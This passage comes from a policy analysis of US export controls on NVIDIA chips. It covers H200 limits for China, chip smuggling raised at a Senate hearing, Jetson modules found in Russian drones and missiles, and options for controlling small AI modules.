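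The limit applies to both uses but restricts training much more than inference, so a Chinese company below it could run a very large chatbot service but could not train a frontier model. The limit equals about 760 H200s. By Epoch AI's figures from the first section, that many chips would need more than four years to train a recent frontier model at their peak 16-bit speed, and longer in practice. Even at a tenth of that speed, they could produce about 750 chatbot replies a second, or 65 million a day.

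This may change where Chinese companies train and run their models. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of the research firm's findings, reports that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run their models on computers abroad. If so, the American rule would shift the most demanding work onto chips that China owns, which could increase demand for domestic and smuggled chips.

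The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear the chips will be diverted from those countries. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt. The rule formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan to license chips worldwide that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Morrison Foerster lists no change to the score at which an individual chip needs a licence.

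### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never before acknowledged that the company's advanced chips were being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that NVIDIA had complied with the export rules.

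The size of the trade is uncertain. AIAIAI.FYI quotes SemiAnalysis's estimate that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. Assuming about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. This would exceed the 890,000 H200s that CNAS thinks China could buy legally, and enforcement would then matter at least as much as the limits. However, the 1.5-gigawatt estimate comes from only one firm.

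In the written Statement of Jensen Huang (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive told senators that the company had created the post of chief compliance officer and a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. Huang also said he did not believe that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought NVIDIA chips, was diverting them to China. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, complained that Chinese developers were also remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November rule adds licence requirements for all three countries.

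Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that, as the investigation continued, the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senators also suggested calling NVIDIA's board members.

### The score of a Jetson module

All of this concerns data-centre chips. The Jetson Orin Nano Super, the drone-class module from earlier sections, scores far below every limit. Its advertised speed of 67 trillion 8-bit operations a second would give a score of 536, a third of the lowest limit, but its correct score is about half that.

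The advertised speed assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip multiplications by zero, and it includes the skipped operations. The bureau counts only dense operations, which are done without this shortcut. NVIDIA lists the module at 33 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second and 17 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying each figure by its bit length gives 264 and 272, and the higher number is the module's score. That is about a sixth of the limit for data-centre chips and less than 6 per cent of the 4,800 limit that applies to the module.

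The total score of a country's chips is a poor guide to how many weapons it can equip, though it is a reasonable guide to how large a model the country can train. Modules for 100,000 drones would have a combined score of about 27 million, equal to some 1,700 H200s, or 0.2 per cent of what CNAS says the January rule would let China buy. They would cost about $40 million at the current price of $399 each. Yet the modules could steer the drones to their targets after the drones had lost their radio links, which H200s in a data centre could not do.

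The newer Jetson Thor is much closer to the limit. NVIDIA rates it at 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which would score 8,280, but this figure also assumes sparsity. If the dense speed is half that, as on the Orin, the score is about 4,140, below the limit of 4,800 for chips that are not sold for data centres. A successor 16 per cent faster would reach that limit. If NVIDIA marketed the same chip for data centres, it could already need a licence, depending on its density.

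### Classifications and other restrictions

Every product under US export rules has a classification code. The distributor Arrow's *NVIDIA® Jetson Orin™ Nano 8GB* page lists the module under 5A992.c, which covers mass-market goods with encryption. Arrow gives the same code to the more powerful Orin NX and to the Thor module (Jetson T5000). The category is defined by the ability to encrypt data, not the ability to run AI. The computer maker Lenovo's *Export classification notice* gives the same code to one of the company's products.

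In a compliance document from November 2025, NVIDIA put the developer kit for DRIVE AGX Thor, the car version of Thor, under a different code, 4A994.L. That code covers computers whose chips perform at least 8 trillion operations a second, among other criteria. The US government therefore already has a category with a limit low enough to include many small AI computers, but the ordinary rules require a licence to export goods in it to only a few countries. NVIDIA warns that its classifications are for information only and that users are responsible for complying with the law.

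Even with a low score, a Jetson is subject to separate restrictions based on its destination, recipient and use. Lenovo's notice allows its product to go anywhere except a short list of embargoed countries. Russia is not on that list, and sales there are banned mostly under rules that the United States adopted after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The retailer Waveshare's *N-VIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit* page states that NVIDIA prohibits sales to Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and several other places, and to blacklisted companies anywhere, and it also rules out military use.

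Officials must approve an H200 before it can lawfully go to China. But a Jetson can go to a buyer in most countries without official review, and the law is broken only if the module later reaches a forbidden place or user, by which time the seller may not know where it is.

### Jetson modules in Russian weapons

Ukrainian investigators have found these modules in Russian weapons ranging from small drones to a cruise missile. Ukraine's military intelligence service publishes a database of foreign parts from Russian weapons, which held 6,377 component records in November 2026. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026), from a lawyer's newsletter, found nine NVIDIA records in the database. The parts came from Lancet and V2U attack drones, Shahed-type drones, two kinds of ZALA drone, the Klyn drone and the S-71M missile. Each record is for a type of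 component, so the count doesn't show how many modules Russia has used.

The S-71M Monochrome, a stealthy missile that Russia's Su-57 fighter can launch, is the most sophisticated of these weapons. It has a range of 300 km and a 250 kg warhead. Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin NX with 16 GB of memory in the wreckage of one, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*. Analysts think the module processes images from the missile's camera to find the target and correct the missile's course. Investigators can identify the module from its serial number, but its role is less certain because they have not published the missile's software.

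The markings date the processor's packaging to October 2025, three and a half years after NVIDIA stopped selling directly to Russia, so Russia was still getting recent modules and not just using up old stock. The module scores about 630, so it would need no licence for its performance. Arrow's NVIDIA® Jetson Orin™ NX 16GB page lists it at $699, or $599 each for orders of at least 1,000.

NVIDIA replied that Jetson Orin modules are consumer-grade products for students, developers and startups. It said that they are not available in Russia or designed for military purposes, and that many resellers sell used ones. It also said "we cannot track products after they are sold", but that it would act against any customer found to be violating export rules. The processor in this missile was packaged in October 2025, which left little time for a first owner to use and resell it, so the second-hand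 explanation is possible but less convincing here.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle tried to measure the whole trade from customs records, and found that more than 300 companies had sent at least $108 million of NVIDIA hardware to Russia since February 2022 (TechSpot, *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia*, 2026). Most of them did so only once (Morales, *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*, 2026). The total includes all NVIDIA hardware, so we can't tell from it how many modules went into weapons. If the $108 million had all been spent on Orin NX modules at $699 each, it would have bought about 155,000, and the real number must be lower.

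Russia needs only a small part of such a flow. Even at 50 V2U drones a day, the most that Stepanenko reported for mid-2025, a year's supply of modules at $699 each would cost less than $13 million. Customs officers would have to find these modules, each small enough to hold in one hand, among billions of dollars of ordinary electronics trade.

### Proposals to control small modules

US officials are considering tighter export rules for Jetson modules but have not decided which models to include, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026). The simplest change would be lowering the 4,800 limit for non-data-centre chips. The table shows where several devices fall. It uses the makers' speeds and, where only a sparse speed is available, assumes the dense speed is half of it.

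| Device | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Hailo-8L, the AI chip on the hobby board in earlier sections | 100 |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 270 |
| AI processor in an iPhone 16 Pro | 280 |
| Jetson Orin NX 16GB, as in the S-71M | 630 |
| RTX 4060, a mid-range gaming card | 970 |
| Jetson Thor T5000 | 4,140 |
| Current limit for these products | 4,800 |

If Apple's speed figure refers to 8-bit numbers, as most analysts assume, a limit low enough to cover the Orin Nano Super would also cover a flagship phone. That limit would still not cover the Hailo-8L, which is fast enough to steer a drone. No performance limit separates weapons from consumer goods, because guiding a drone onto a truck takes less computing power than many phones have.

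Naming particular models avoids this problem, and officials seem to have that in mind. They could require licences for Jetson modules in countries from which goods often reach Russia, without restricting phones. This would still be a considerable burden on civilian buyers. NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit* page sends customers to Amazon and several electronics shops, and Jetson users include universities and makers of farm machines, warehouse robots and medical equipment. A small company abroad might wait weeks or months for a licence to buy a $399 part. Some companies would buy a Chinese module instead, and so would Russia. Ukraine, whose drone makers use the same modules, would need an exemption that also covered its foreign suppliers.

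Checks on large orders would burden fewer people, because a student buys one module while a weapons programme needs thousands. A distributor could verify the buyer and the intended product for any order of, say, 100 or more. The checks would miss modules sold second-hand, but they would raise the price and slow the supply of a part that Russia needs every day, which is a more realistic aim than cutting it off.

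Penalties for sellers have a limited effect on the trade that Yle found. If most exporters ship to Russia only once, blacklisting a company afterwards seldom prevents another shipment. Blacklisting works better against the minority who ship repeatedly and against distributors who keep supplying customers after warnings.

Location tracking is the most promising remedy for data-centre chips but probably the least suitable for chips in drones. CNAS recommends that the bureau require chips to verify their location, and notes that NVIDIA has reportedly developed technology that begins to do this. An H200 stays in one building with a permanent network connection and is expensive enough to justify tracking. A Jetson often runs in a mine, on a ship or in a field with no connection. If it had to report its position before running, it would not work for many legitimate users. If it had to report only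 when connected, it could not be tracked on a drone without a radio.
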